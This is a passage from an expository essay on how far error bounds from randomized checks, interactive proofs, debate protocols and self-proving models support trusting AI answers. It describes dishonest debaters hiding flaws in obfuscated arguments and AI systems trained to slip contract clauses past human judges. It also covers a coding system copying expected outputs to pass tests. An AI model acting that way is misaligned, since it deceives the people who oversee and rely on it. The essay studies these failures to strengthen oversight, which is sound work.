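Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) takes a different approach. As Easwaran describes it, a person assigns probabilities only to a limited stock of sentences, such as those short enough for her to grasp, and her credences need only respect deductions that stay within that stock. Gaifman shows how to handle randomized primality tests this way. Easwaran still has a doubt, because a proof made up entirely of short sentences might be so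 long that a mathematician could reasonably remain unsure of its conclusion.

So no formal theory of such credences is complete, but the calculation needs only part of one, including a value for the probability that the test would pass *if the claim were false*. Standard theory leaves that probability undefined when the claim is a logical truth, because the condition is then impossible. But before running the test, the verifier has a definite expectation about what would happen whether the claim is true or false, and Easwaran takes this to be what makes the test informative. He also says that a number that has passed Miller–Rabin should be reported as "probably a prime", not as "a probable prime", as mathematicians sometimes call it. The second phrase suggests a kind of number, but having passed a test is no more a mathematical property than having been written in red ink.

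### Many claims and one lucky pass

An error bound applies to one claim and one run of the check. If each false claim has a one-in-a-million chance of passing and someone submits a million of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. An AI system can easily produce millions of claims, so this is a practical concern.

If the claims are all different, the prior already accounts for the problem, provided the verifier chooses it with the whole pool in mind. Suppose that one claim in a million is true. On average, one true claim and one false claim will pass in every million, so a passing claim is about as likely to be false as true (the 49 per cent at the bottom right of the table). A verifier who saw only the passing claim, and gave it a prior of one in two because it looked sensible, would be far too confident that it was true.

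Repeating the check on the same claim weakens the guarantee in a different way. If a prover can try a false claim a thousand times and report only a success, its chance of passing rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The verifier can prevent this by recording which claims have failed. When true claims always pass, a single failure proves the claim false, so she never needs to test it again.

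When a schedule fails, the organizer will naturally ask the chatbot to correct it, and the corrected version is a new claim. Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantees cover a single review of one fixed claim and don't control the error over repeated cycles of revision and review. If each review has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a faulty schedule, the chance that she has accepted at least one after reviewing 14 faulty versions is just over half.

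She can compensate by tightening the test. The chance that at least one of n false claims passes is at most n times the chance that each one does, so dividing the error bound for each claim by n keeps the total within her limit. For a million claims, that takes twenty more rounds of a test that halves the error each round. If she doesn't know how many revisions there will be, she can allow half of her total error for the first version, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third, and so on. With a total of 5 per cent, the first version has to pass six rounds and each later version one more than the last, so the tenth has to pass fifteen. She has to make new random draws each time, or the prover could fit the new version to the old questions.

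### Doubts that repetition cannot remove

After forty rounds, the formula gives an error bound below one in a trillion. No verifier should be that confident, because the formula assumes that the check works as designed.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a bug makes her program pass every answer. A wrong answer can now pass by luck or because of the bug, and more rounds make only the lucky pass less likely. If the prior probability that the answer is correct is one in a hundred, the probability that it is wrong after twenty passes is about 0.99 per cent, a hundred times the figure in the table. After forty passes it is 0.98 per cent, and further rounds don't lower it. From the fourteenth round on, the bug accounts for most of the remaining risk.

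A pass is also evidence that the program has the bug, because a broken program passes everything while a working one would pass only about one in a hundred of these answers. Once an unlikely answer has passed, the probability that the program is broken rises from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent. The verifier can test the program on answers she knows are wrong. This quickly exposes a program that passes everything, but not one that fails only on certain unusual inputs. She can also run a second program on another machine. If each has one chance in 10,000 of being broken and the faults are independent, the chance that both are broken is one in 100 million. But the faults may not be independent, because programs often share code, a source of random numbers or a misreading of the same theorem.

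Random numbers have attracted more suspicion than any other part of the method. In *More on conclusiveness of proofs* (1997), a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, the philosopher Don Fallis points out that most computers use a deterministic procedure, so they almost certainly do not pick a number at random when the algorithm calls for one. A primality test only needs the procedure to be as likely as a truly random process to hit a base that exposes a composite number, and Fallis asks whether anyone has good evidence that it is. Using coin tosses or radioactive decay instead doesn't fully answer him, since some deterministic theories of quantum mechanics fit the observations equally well.

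The worry has some basis in experience. Science News describes a 1992 case in which physicists discovered that "high-quality" generators that had passed a battery of randomness tests could still produce incorrect results in simulations. But Wolfram observes in *Randomized algorithms* that most randomized algorithms are not very demanding, and that even simple generators nearly always work well for them. That is reassuring when the number or matrix being checked was chosen without regard to the generator, but not when it comes from a prover that can predict the draws.

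Fallis thinks that scientists should still accept the results of randomized tests. An experimenter who concludes that a drug slows people's reactions has to assume that eye colour makes no difference. She has never tested this, but her background theory gives her good reason to assume it. Background theory gives the same sort of support to the assumption that radioactive decay is random enough for a primality test. Mathematicians could decline to rely on physics, but Fallis argues that they should then probably also suspend judgement on the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which depends on facts about how processors work.

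The theorem behind a check can also be wrong. Easwaran acknowledges that confidence in a Miller–Rabin result should include some doubt about Rabin's proof that the method works. He considers this doubt small compared with the doubt about some results that mathematicians accept, such as the classification of finite simple groups. The proof of that result is about 10,000 pages long, and no single person has been able to follow all of it. Conventional proofs therefore also have a minimum level of doubt, which may be higher for long proofs.

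### When a person carries out the checks

If the verifier works by hand, her own mistakes become part of the error. Zhang and colleagues build them into the bound for each round. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the reviewer carries it out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. She then catches a false claim with probability at least c(1 − q), so it passes with probability at most

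1 − c(1 − q).

For a check with q = 1/2 and a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time, the error bound for one round is 0.55 instead of 0.5. Over twenty rounds, this raises the bound from about one in a million to about one in 156,000.

Repetition can overcome these slips, unlike the bug, because the model requires c to hold in every round, whatever has happened before and however the prover words its replies. An organizer who occasionally misreads a time may satisfy this strong condition. But one who believes that 12:30 a.m. is just after noon will make the same mistake in every round where it matters, so her error also has a floor that repetition can't lower. Zhang and colleagues state that an average success rate across people or tasks is not evidence for such a per-round bound.

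The reviewer keeps a running *evidence value*, which starts at 1. Each pass divides it by the bound for that round, and a failure sets it to 0 and ends the review. She accepts when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest probability she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5 per cent, she needs a value of 20. With a bound of 0.55 per round, the value is 19.9 after five passes and 36 after six, so she accepts after the sixth.

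The threshold works for the same reason that a gambler can't expect to get rich in a fair casino. If the claim is false, the probability of a pass in the next round is at most 0.55. A pass multiplies the value by 1/0.55 and a failure reduces it to 0, so the value cannot grow on average. A gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without borrowing, has at most one chance in 20 of ever holding 20 dollars. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however the gambler plays and whenever he stops. The reviewer can therefore base each question on the conversation so far and stop as soon as the value reaches the threshold, as long as each round's bound is valid and she fixes it before the round.

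An evidence value of 36 does not mean that the odds are 36 to 1 in favour of the claim, because it doesn't account for the claim's prior probability or for how often a true claim would pass. With this reviewer, a true claim might pass all six rounds only 53 per cent of the time (0.9^6), even if the LLM's replies are always adequate. If both bounds are at their worst, six passes multiply the odds in favour by about 19. A claim that started with a 1 per cent chance of being true is then only about 16 per cent likely to be true, even though the reviewer has correctly followed a procedure that accepts at most 5 per cent of false claims.

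Extra rounds also have a drawback here that they did not have with a perfect checker. Each one gives a true claim another chance to fail because the reviewer makes a mistake or the LLM replies inadequately. The tolerated rate of false acceptance therefore sets a minimum number of rounds, and the tolerated rate of false rejection sets a maximum. In one example, Zhang and colleagues assume that a false claim passes a correct check 20 per cent of the time, and that the reviewer's accuracy starts at 98.5 per cent and falls by a tenth of a percentage point per round as she tires. They allow 10 per cent false acceptance and 20 per cent false rejection, and any review of two to eleven rounds stays within both limits. A twelfth round would lower the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims from just over 80 per cent to 78 per cent.

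Sometimes no number of rounds can guarantee both a low risk of accepting a faulty schedule and a reasonable chance of accepting a correct one. For a schedule with ten sessions and 100 requirements, one random draw may have only a 1 per cent chance of finding a fault. If the reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time and the limit on false acceptance is 5 per cent, the organizer needs 332 passed checks. If she makes a random draw in only a fifth of the rounds and spends the rest following up whatever looks suspicious, she needs 1,663, because the follow-up questions have no proven chance of finding a fault. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes that many rounds is about 10^−76. She would do much better to check all 100 requirements once.

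Zhang and colleagues also compare several small checks with one big check that takes the same total effort. The claim being checked is that a 20×20 matrix is the product of two others, modulo 101. The reviewer either multiplies the matrices in full or runs Freivalds' check five times, using the same calculating tool in both cases. The targets are to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and reject at most 10 per cent of true ones.

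| Review | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

The full multiplication is an exact method, but it misses its target because the reviewer in the model has a 6.2 per cent chance of making a mistake. Five is the only number of random checks that works, since four would accept too many wrong products and six might reject too many correct ones.

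The human parameters in this comparison are assumptions, since nobody measured how often people make mistakes on either task. Zhang and colleagues chose a formula in which accuracy rises with effort and expertise and falls with *cognitive load*, the amount a person has to read and keep in mind. They assigned the full multiplication a load of 0.20. With a load of 0.10, the full multiplication would meet both targets and accept more correct products than the five small checks. The false-acceptance bound also treats every check done incorrectly as a pass. This is conservative, because someone who makes a mistake while multiplying matrices will usually get a result that disagrees with the claimed product, and will therefore reject the claim. The assumption penalizes the full multiplication most, because a single mistake there decides the outcome.

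Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is untested whether people can reliably carry out such checks. Their simulations use an LLM as the reviewer, so they cannot settle the question. They also cite a discouraging 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

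Even if the parameters were right, meeting both targets would not be enough to make a passing answer credible. Given the figures for the five checks, a product with a prior probability of one in a hundred of being correct could pass and still have up to a 78 per cent probability of being wrong.

### Setting the bound by the costs

How small the error bound should be depends on what the verifier stands to lose. Let L be the loss from accepting a wrong answer and W the loss from rejecting a right one. After a pass, accepting is the better choice if the probability that the answer is wrong, times L, is less than the probability that it is right, times W. When right answers always pass, this comes to

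e < (W/L) × p/(1 − p).

For accepting an answer to be justified, the error bound must be smaller than the prior odds in favour of the answer divided by how many times worse a wrong acceptance is than a wrong rejection. Easwaran gives a similar condition for someone who believes only what she is sufficiently sure of, where how bad each error is determines how sure she must be. If a wrong acceptance is 40 times as bad as a wrong rejection, she should accept only answers with less than one chance in 41 of being wrong.

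Suppose a faulty schedule would cost the organizer $20,000 in rebooked flights and rooms, while rejecting a good one would cost her $500 for a replacement. If she thinks the schedule is equally likely to be good or faulty before testing, she needs an error bound below 1/40 to accept it, which takes six rounds of a test that halves the error each time. If she gives it only a one in a hundred chance of being good, she needs a bound below 1/3,960, which takes twelve rounds. If there is also one chance in 10,000 that her program passes every schedule, that chance and the test's error must together stay below 1/3,960, which takes thirteen rounds. If she was 99 per cent confident in the schedule before any test, she could accept it without one, though a cheap check would still be worth running.

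The rule gives the minimum evidence she needs before accepting. If checks take little effort and never reject a right answer, she might as well run more. If she does them by hand, she has to weigh the added protection against more false rejections. Suppose she does each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, each check has q = 1/2, the prior is even, and the losses from each kind of mistake are as before. If her errors are as harmful as the bounds allow, her expected loss is lowest at eleven rounds, where she rejects about a fifth of the correct schedules. If accepting a faulty schedule were only four times as bad as rejecting a correct one, eight rounds would be best.

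People already accept small error probabilities when much depends on the result. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Fallis (2002) quotes David Harel's ironic remark about using probabilistic algorithms only for "petty, down-to-earth matters" such as wealth and health. Mathematicians will not use such algorithms to establish theorems, even though Fallis says they can provide very good evidence.

The floor matters again when the stakes are very high. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer would be a million times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it might be for a calculation on which many lives depend. At even prior odds, the verifier needs an error bound below one in a million, which twenty rounds would provide if the checker were certain to work. But if there is one chance in 10,000 that the checker passes everything, that chance alone is a hundred times her limit, and running more rounds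 does not reduce it. She should reject the answer even if it passes every round, or put the effort into a checker that she has better reason to trust.

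## Which questions allow such a check

The checks described so far work on matrix products, prime numbers and lists of logical clauses, which few people ask a chatbot about. A check on any other question needs the same four things to have an error bound. The answer has to be definitely right or wrong. Someone has to write a *specification*, the exact statement that the check tests. Each test needs a known minimum chance of exposing a wrong answer, whatever the prover does. And the verifier needs reference data that the prover cannot alter.

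The conference schedule meets these conditions only because the organizer prepares for the check. As Zhang and colleagues specify, she has to write out a complete list of requirements before the dialogue begins. If the schedule violates only a requirement she left out, she cannot find the fault, however many draws she makes.

| Question | Definite answer | Exact specification | Known chance of exposing an error | Reference data |
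|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is C the product of A and B? | Yes | Yes | At least 1/2 per random vector | The matrices A and B |
| Does this schedule have a conflict? | Yes | Yes, given a complete list | At least 1/2,000 per draw from 2,000 requirements | Speaker and room records |
| Does this patient have the disease? | Usually | Often | Only average rates | Scans and laboratory results |
| Will unemployment be above 8 per cent in ten years? | Not yet known | Yes | None before the date | None before the date |
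| May I break a promise to help a stranger? | Disputed | None agreed | None | None agreed |

The medical case comes closest to qualifying. Suppose that an AI system says a patient is healthy and that a blood test detects 95 per cent of cases. That figure is an average over patients, not the probability of detecting the disease in each one. The AI system may miss mostly early cases, and the blood test may miss those too. Repeating the test may not help, because whatever hid the disease the first time is probably still there. A biopsy can sometimes provide a conclusive check, but it is invasive.

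Anyone can check the unemployment forecast in a minute once the official figure is out. Until then, a verifier can only check whether the system's probabilities are consistent with each other. If the system gives a 30 per cent chance of unemployment above 8 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of unemployment above 9 per cent, it has made a mistake, because unemployment cannot be above 9 per cent without also being above 8 per cent. But consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong, and even in ten years' time, one outcome will not show whether 30 per cent was the right probability.

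Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have true answers, and those who think they do don't agree on how to find them. Parts of a moral argument may still be checkable, such as a claim about what a policy would cost.

Besides contested judgements, Zhang and colleagues leave out claims about how a program behaves on every input. Such a claim can be exact and definitely true or false, but a random check also needs a reasonable chance of detecting an error. If a program fails on only one of 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, a verifier who tries a billion random inputs has less than one chance in ten billion of finding the fault.

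### The gap between question and specification

A check tests whether an answer meets a specification, but the person usually asked a question in ordinary words, and the specification can miss part of what they meant. The organizer wants a schedule that will work on the day, but Zhang and colleagues define a conflict so that back-to-back sessions are allowed. A schedule can therefore meet every requirement on the list and still fail because a speaker finishes in one building at 11:00 and has to start across town at 11:00.

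Software tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list, and tests only whether the output is in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list passes, since an empty list is never out of order. Another test might reject correct programs because it requires a format that the programmer never specified. If the AI system can open the file of expected outputs, the programmer has also lost control of the reference data, and the score depends on how she treats cheating. A system that passes 60 of 100 tasks, 20 of them by copying the expected output, scores 60 per cent if she counts those 20 as successes, 40 per cent if she counts them as failures, and 50 per cent if she leaves them out.

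A *proof assistant* such as Lean, the formal language into which Kevin Barreto had Price's proof translated, checks a proof without any randomness. A small program called the kernel checks every step by fixed rules and rejects a wrong step every time, unless the kernel has a bug. For checking a derivation, this is better than any randomized test. But the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement, which a person or an AI system had to write.

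Small slips in the statement can make a hard theorem trivial. Price's conjecture was about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Suppose a translator had written that no number in the set divides *any* number in the set. Every number divides itself, so only the empty set would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof of almost any claim about non-empty sets of this kind. Lean's conventions can also cause slips. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, for example, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A mathematician who wants to prove that one natural number is at least as large as another might write that their difference is at least 0, which in Lean is true of any two natural numbers.

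Zhang and colleagues raise this problem about Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a 2023 method that turns an informal proof into formal subgoals for a proof assistant. The proof assistant checks each subgoal exactly, but the formal theorem may still not match the informal claim. Further passes do not make a mismatch less likely, just as they do not make a bug in the verifier's program less likely. To find a mismatch, someone has to read and understand the formal statement and every definition it relies on. That is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it may take training that neither Price nor Brooks had.

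### Computations that consult an oracle

Some specifications contain a step that nobody can write as a formula. For example, a contract is acceptable if a lawyer would approve its clauses, and a summary is accurate if it agrees with certain web pages. Computer scientists model such a step as an *oracle*, a source that a computation can query without seeing how it produces its answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give human judgement and the web as examples in *How to Avoid Debate*.

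Standard interactive proofs fail here, as the sum-check protocol shows. The verifier in the worked example needed a formula for g to compute g(7, 20) in the last step. If the values of g had come from a lawyer who rules on clauses, each coded as a string of zeros and ones, she could not have asked him for g(7, 20), because (7, 20) does not code a clause. The proof that IP = PSPACE also relies on evaluating a formula at such points. A result *relativizes* if it remains true whichever oracle the computation may consult, and IP = PSPACE does not relativize.

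No protocol can fix this for every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan that relativizing interactive proofs cannot cover all computations. The difficulty is the same as with the proof that has one bad line in a million. If a contract is acceptable only when the lawyer would approve every clause, and only his ruling can reveal the one he would reject, a few random questions will probably miss that clause.

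Chen and colleagues therefore look for computations in which a single answer matters less. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If a changed answer would lead to different later questions, the definition uses those new questions. The computation must be robust for every input of the given length, which is a strong requirement. Suppose a translated manual counts as acceptable if readers approve at least 95 per cent of its sentences. A manual with 97 per cent approval remains acceptable if 1 per cent of the verdicts change, but one with 95.5 per cent might not. The rule is 1 per cent robust only if none of the manuals it could be applied to scores close to 95 per cent.

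In their simplest protocol for robust computations, the prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, which prevents a prover with realistic computing power from later swapping in a different one. It then convinces the verifier that the fingerprinted record leads to the claimed result, using a compact argument whose length hardly depends on the size of the computation. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks the oracle those questions herself.

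With ε at 1 per cent, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether the computation asked ten thousand or ten million. If more than 1 per cent of the recorded answers are false, the probability that all 200 draws miss them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If fewer are false, they cannot change the result, because the computation is robust. Chen and colleagues state the overall error bound loosely as 1/2. Asking 1,375 questions would reduce the chance of missing the false answers to below one in a million. For a plain tally like the one for the manual, the verifier could sample sentences without help from a prover. The protocol becomes useful when a long computation determines which questions to ask and what follows from the answers.

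Their other condition restricts only the oracle. An oracle is *low-degree* if, once its questions are encoded as elements of a finite field, a polynomial of modest degree over that field gives all its answers. The prover commits to two polynomials, one that encodes the questions in order and one that encodes the answers. The verifier asks for the values of both polynomials at a random element of the field. She puts the first value to the oracle as a question and checks that the reply equals the second value. If any recorded answer were false, the answer polynomial would differ from the correct one, and by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma the two would almost never agree at a random point, so a single question to the oracle is enough.

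Here 2^−σ is the error bound, and d is the number of levels the questions fall into when some depend on the answers to others.

| What the theorem assumes | Questions the verifier puts to the oracle | Provers the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | Proportional to σ/ε | All |
| ε-robust, questions in d levels | Roughly proportional to σd/ε | All |
| ε-robust, with cryptography | 2/ε, for a bound of 1/2 | Those limited to polynomial time |
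| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | Those limited to polynomial time |

The protocols that cover all provers do not use the fingerprint, and they require more computation from the verifier's program. Its running time includes a term that grows with the total number of oracle questions in the computation, so with a fixed ε these protocols save far more human judgement than computer time.

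The single question in the low-degree case is a random element of the field, so it will almost never be a real question that a lawyer, for example, could answer. For a database, there is a standard way to extend the table of entries to a low-degree polynomial, which gives the question an answer. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so somebody the verifier trusts has to compute it. Chen and colleagues present this protocol as a step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

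Robustness is the more natural assumption for human judgement, and they suggest that people could often create it by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They have not tried the protocols in practice, and they leave open which realistic tasks are robust. They also point out that their verifier has a full description of the computation and lacks only the power to run it. Someone who has no idea how to judge a contract, even clause by clause with a lawyer's help, has no such description to give the prover.

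### Debate between two AI systems

Another way around the problem is to add a second prover. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers before a human judge, narrowing their disagreement until they reach a question the judge can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long piece of code. One system writes it, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The dispute moves to one step of the function, then to a library it calls, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version number without reading the code.

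In theory this works for every question in PSPACE, and the result relativizes, because the judge only faces real questions. But it assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them argues for the truth. In the original theory, both also had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might need an impossibly long computation to answer a lie that took little computation to produce.

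Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed the last point in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols, the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is, so a person might see only a few sentences of a long legal contract. The three researchers also extended the results to judgements that vary at random, and checked the main theorem of that part in Lean. However, the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For the piece of code, they would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

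Debaters who may leave most of the argument unwritten run into the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a number N is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. The debater divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor of N. Its opponent can run the Miller–Rabin test and be practically certain that at least one of the ten claims is false, but to identify which, it would have to find a factor, and much of modern cryptography depends on nobody being able to do that. If the opponent guesses a range, the dishonest debater splits that range into ten more. Both debaters know that the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it. Testing whether N is prime doesn't require a debate, but the same tactic works on questions that have no such test, and Brown-Cohen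 and colleagues report that it arose unprompted in Barnes's experiments.

Their reply changes the opponent's task. A *prover* still breaks the claim into subclaims, but the opponent, now an *estimator*, only states how probable each one is. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces the estimate. The prover gains only if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and its gain is proportional to the size of the error. If exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither side knows which, the estimator gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. The claim about whichever range the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. After another split into ten, it is off by about 0.01. The prover no longer benefits from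 a flaw that is hidden from everyone, because it would have to find the flaw to be rewarded.

This also makes the task harder for honest provers, because the estimator can cast doubt on many true subclaims at once. The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions are not too sensitive to errors in their subclaims. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so the argument "most studies support the drug" is stable with ρ = 4. An argument whose ten subclaims must all be true has ρ = 10, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each can be distributed so that exactly one is always wrong.

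By the main theorem, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim in a ρ-stable argument with d levels can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question, however the estimator behaves. The theorem also shows that for any prover there is an estimator, needing not too much more computation than the prover, that limits the prover's average reward to about the same figure multiplied by the fraction of its answers that are correct. Training that rewards the prover in this way should therefore push it towards correct answers. With ρ = 4 and five levels, however, the reward is only 1/4,096, and the estimator has to be accurate enough for a difference that small to be detectable. The estimator's workload also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per level, which is about a billion when q is ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the method takes less work than writing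 out the whole argument when ρ is much smaller than q. That condition suits a body of evidence such as the drug studies, but the method helps little with a conventional mathematical proof, in which every step has to hold.

If the only arguments for a true answer are unstable, the prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish true arguments of that kind from false ones. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities where it needed the overall probability of each subclaim, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and their correction appears in a version dated July 2026.

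The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is also weaker than the error bounds used so far, which cover every wrong answer. It limits a dishonest prover only on average over questions from some distribution. A good average, like a good track record, is compatible with the prover always being wrong on some rare kind of question. The conclusion that the prover will usually be right assumes that training has reached an equilibrium.

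### When human judgement defines the right answer

Theories of this type take the oracle's answers as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with their own model, in which the person is the verifier and can be wrong about a truth that does not depend on her. When the oracle is a group of lawyers, the error bound limits the chance of accepting a contract that *these lawyers* would have rejected if they had ruled on every clause, but not the chance that the contract is bad.

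Robustness narrows the gap between real and perfect lawyers if mistakes are rare. Suppose the computation is 1 per cent robust and the lawyers rule wrongly on half a per cent of the questions put to them. Perfect lawyers would then have produced the same result, because too few answers would change to affect it. Chen and colleagues argue that any sensible procedure based on human judgement should have this property, since its output would otherwise mean little. But if the lawyers are wrong on 5 per cent of the questions, robustness no longer guarantees that perfect lawyers would have produced the same result. The bound on what the actual lawyers would have said is as good as before, and the verifier cannot tell from within the protocol which case applies.

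Majority votes and models with random judgements deal with mistakes that vary from person to person or from day to day, but not with a mistake that everyone makes. If lawyers generally miss the danger in a certain kind of indemnity clause, asking nine of them will produce nine approvals. Their error rate on ordinary contracts may also be a poor guide to their error rate on this one, because the prover wrote it. Training an AI system to get contracts past human judges rewards it for using clauses they misjudge, so the share of wrong rulings could be far higher on its contracts than on those written by people.

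The judges may also lack facts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) says that work in this field usually assumes a function that encodes what people truly want and is hard for them to compute but easy for an AI system. It argues that the system's advantage probably lies less in computing power than in having learned things about the world that people have not. If a system knows from millions of patient records that a drug is dangerous for people with a certain gene, and no doctor knows it, a doctor can't check the claim by breaking it into smaller ones, because she would still need the records or a new trial.

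Including a human verdict in the specification widens the range of checkable questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) starts from the observation that many important tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, so a person has to judge the results. Even the question about the broken promise could have a definite answer if someone defined the right answer as whatever a named panel of twelve people would decide after hearing both sides for an hour. An AI system could predict the verdict, and a suitable check might limit the chance of accepting a false prediction. But someone who thinks the panel would be wrong about promises would learn only how it would vote.

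## What experiments with AI systems have found

Researchers have trained AI models to act as the honest prover in an interactive proof. When nobody can write a sound check for a question, they have also tried using an AI model or a person as the verifier. Less of the error bound holds as these experiments get closer to what people ask chatbots.

### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, begin with a student deciding whether to trust one answer from a chatbot that scores 90 per cent on algebra benchmarks. They propose training a model to give an answer and then prove it correct to a fixed verifier, a short program that people have written and proved sound. They call a model that can usually do this *self-proving*.

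In the experiment, a model computes the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. The GCD of 212 and 159 is 53. To prove this, the model supplies two more whole numbers, 1 and −1, for which 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this sum and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A model that answered 1 would pass the division test but could not complete the proof, because adding whole-number multiples of 212 and 159 always gives a multiple of 53.

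The verifier needs only two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. It makes no random choices and never accepts a wrong answer. The theory of self-proving models allows randomized verifiers and many rounds of questions, but this experiment tested neither.

Amit and colleagues trained very small language models (6.3 million parameters) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates transcripts of an honest prover convincing the verifier. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* (RLVF), the model produces its own proofs, and training reinforces only those that the verifier accepts. RLVF works only if the model already succeeds fairly often, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. In a third method, the transcripts also include intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the two extra numbers.

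| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not trained to prove |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Training on intermediate steps was by far the fastest way to improve the models. Each run took about 75 minutes, while the RLVF run took more than a month on the same machine. The models did more than copy the steps they had seen. Copying would have let them prove answers only for pairs on which Euclid's algorithm finishes within the number of steps shown in training, and all of them did better than that.

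The verifier's error bound of zero holds for every answer and every prover, while the 96 per cent success rate describes one model on 1,000 test pairs drawn in the same way as its training data. On numbers of another size, the same model might prove almost nothing, but the verifier would still reject every wrong answer. In *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture on this work, Paradise (2026) similarly contrasts testing that a model is 99 per cent accurate with deciding whether to trust its output on a particular input.

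When a model often fails to prove its answers, the user still loses correct ones. After transcript learning alone, 39.7 per cent of the answers came without a valid proof, but about 97 per cent of those were correct, based on the figures in the table. This model's failure to prove an answer is therefore hardly any evidence that the answer is wrong.

Each task also needs its own verifier and, so far, its own trained model. Amit and colleagues note that systems that write Lean proofs, or prove geometry theorems as AlphaGeometry does, also fit their definition. They describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large language models, as an implementation of RLVF. But using a check in training does not by itself give the user an error bound. The check has to be sound for every answer, and the user has to be able to run it, which is impossible if it compares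 the model's output with an answer key the user doesn't have.

### Verifiers that have to learn

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier as well as the prover for tasks that have no hand-written verifier, such as checking whether a program does what an English description asks. The verifier is a weaker model that learns from labelled examples how to question the stronger prover and when to believe it.

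These experiments build on *prover–verifier games*, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021. Researchers hope that training will settle into an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, and that the verifier will then be sound. Paradise summarizes the simplest case, a yes-or-no question with a single message from the prover. The equilibria are sound if the verifier has to commit to its strategy first, but some are useless if both sides choose at once. For example, the prover might send gibberish while the verifier ignores it and guesses, and neither would gain by changing alone.

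Hammond and Adam-Day show that even the first result depends on restricting which strategies the players may use. For their own multi-round protocol, they prove that a prover and verifier form a valid proof system exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and is scored on its worst case, not its average. Training may not reach such an equilibrium, so the theorem gives no error bound for an actual trained verifier. Their experiments used simpler training methods than the theory calls for.

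The first experiment used 10,000 small random graphs, each a network of about ten points joined by links. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The verifier can test this by picking a random point in one graph and asking the prover for a matching point in the other. If the prover can supply one, the graphs are probably isomorphic. Verifiers that could question a single prover learned to classify pairs of graphs almost perfectly. Accuracy did not improve in a protocol where the verifier couldn't ask questions, or in two protocols with a second prover. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task, because the random-point strategy is impossible without questions and harder to learn with two provers.

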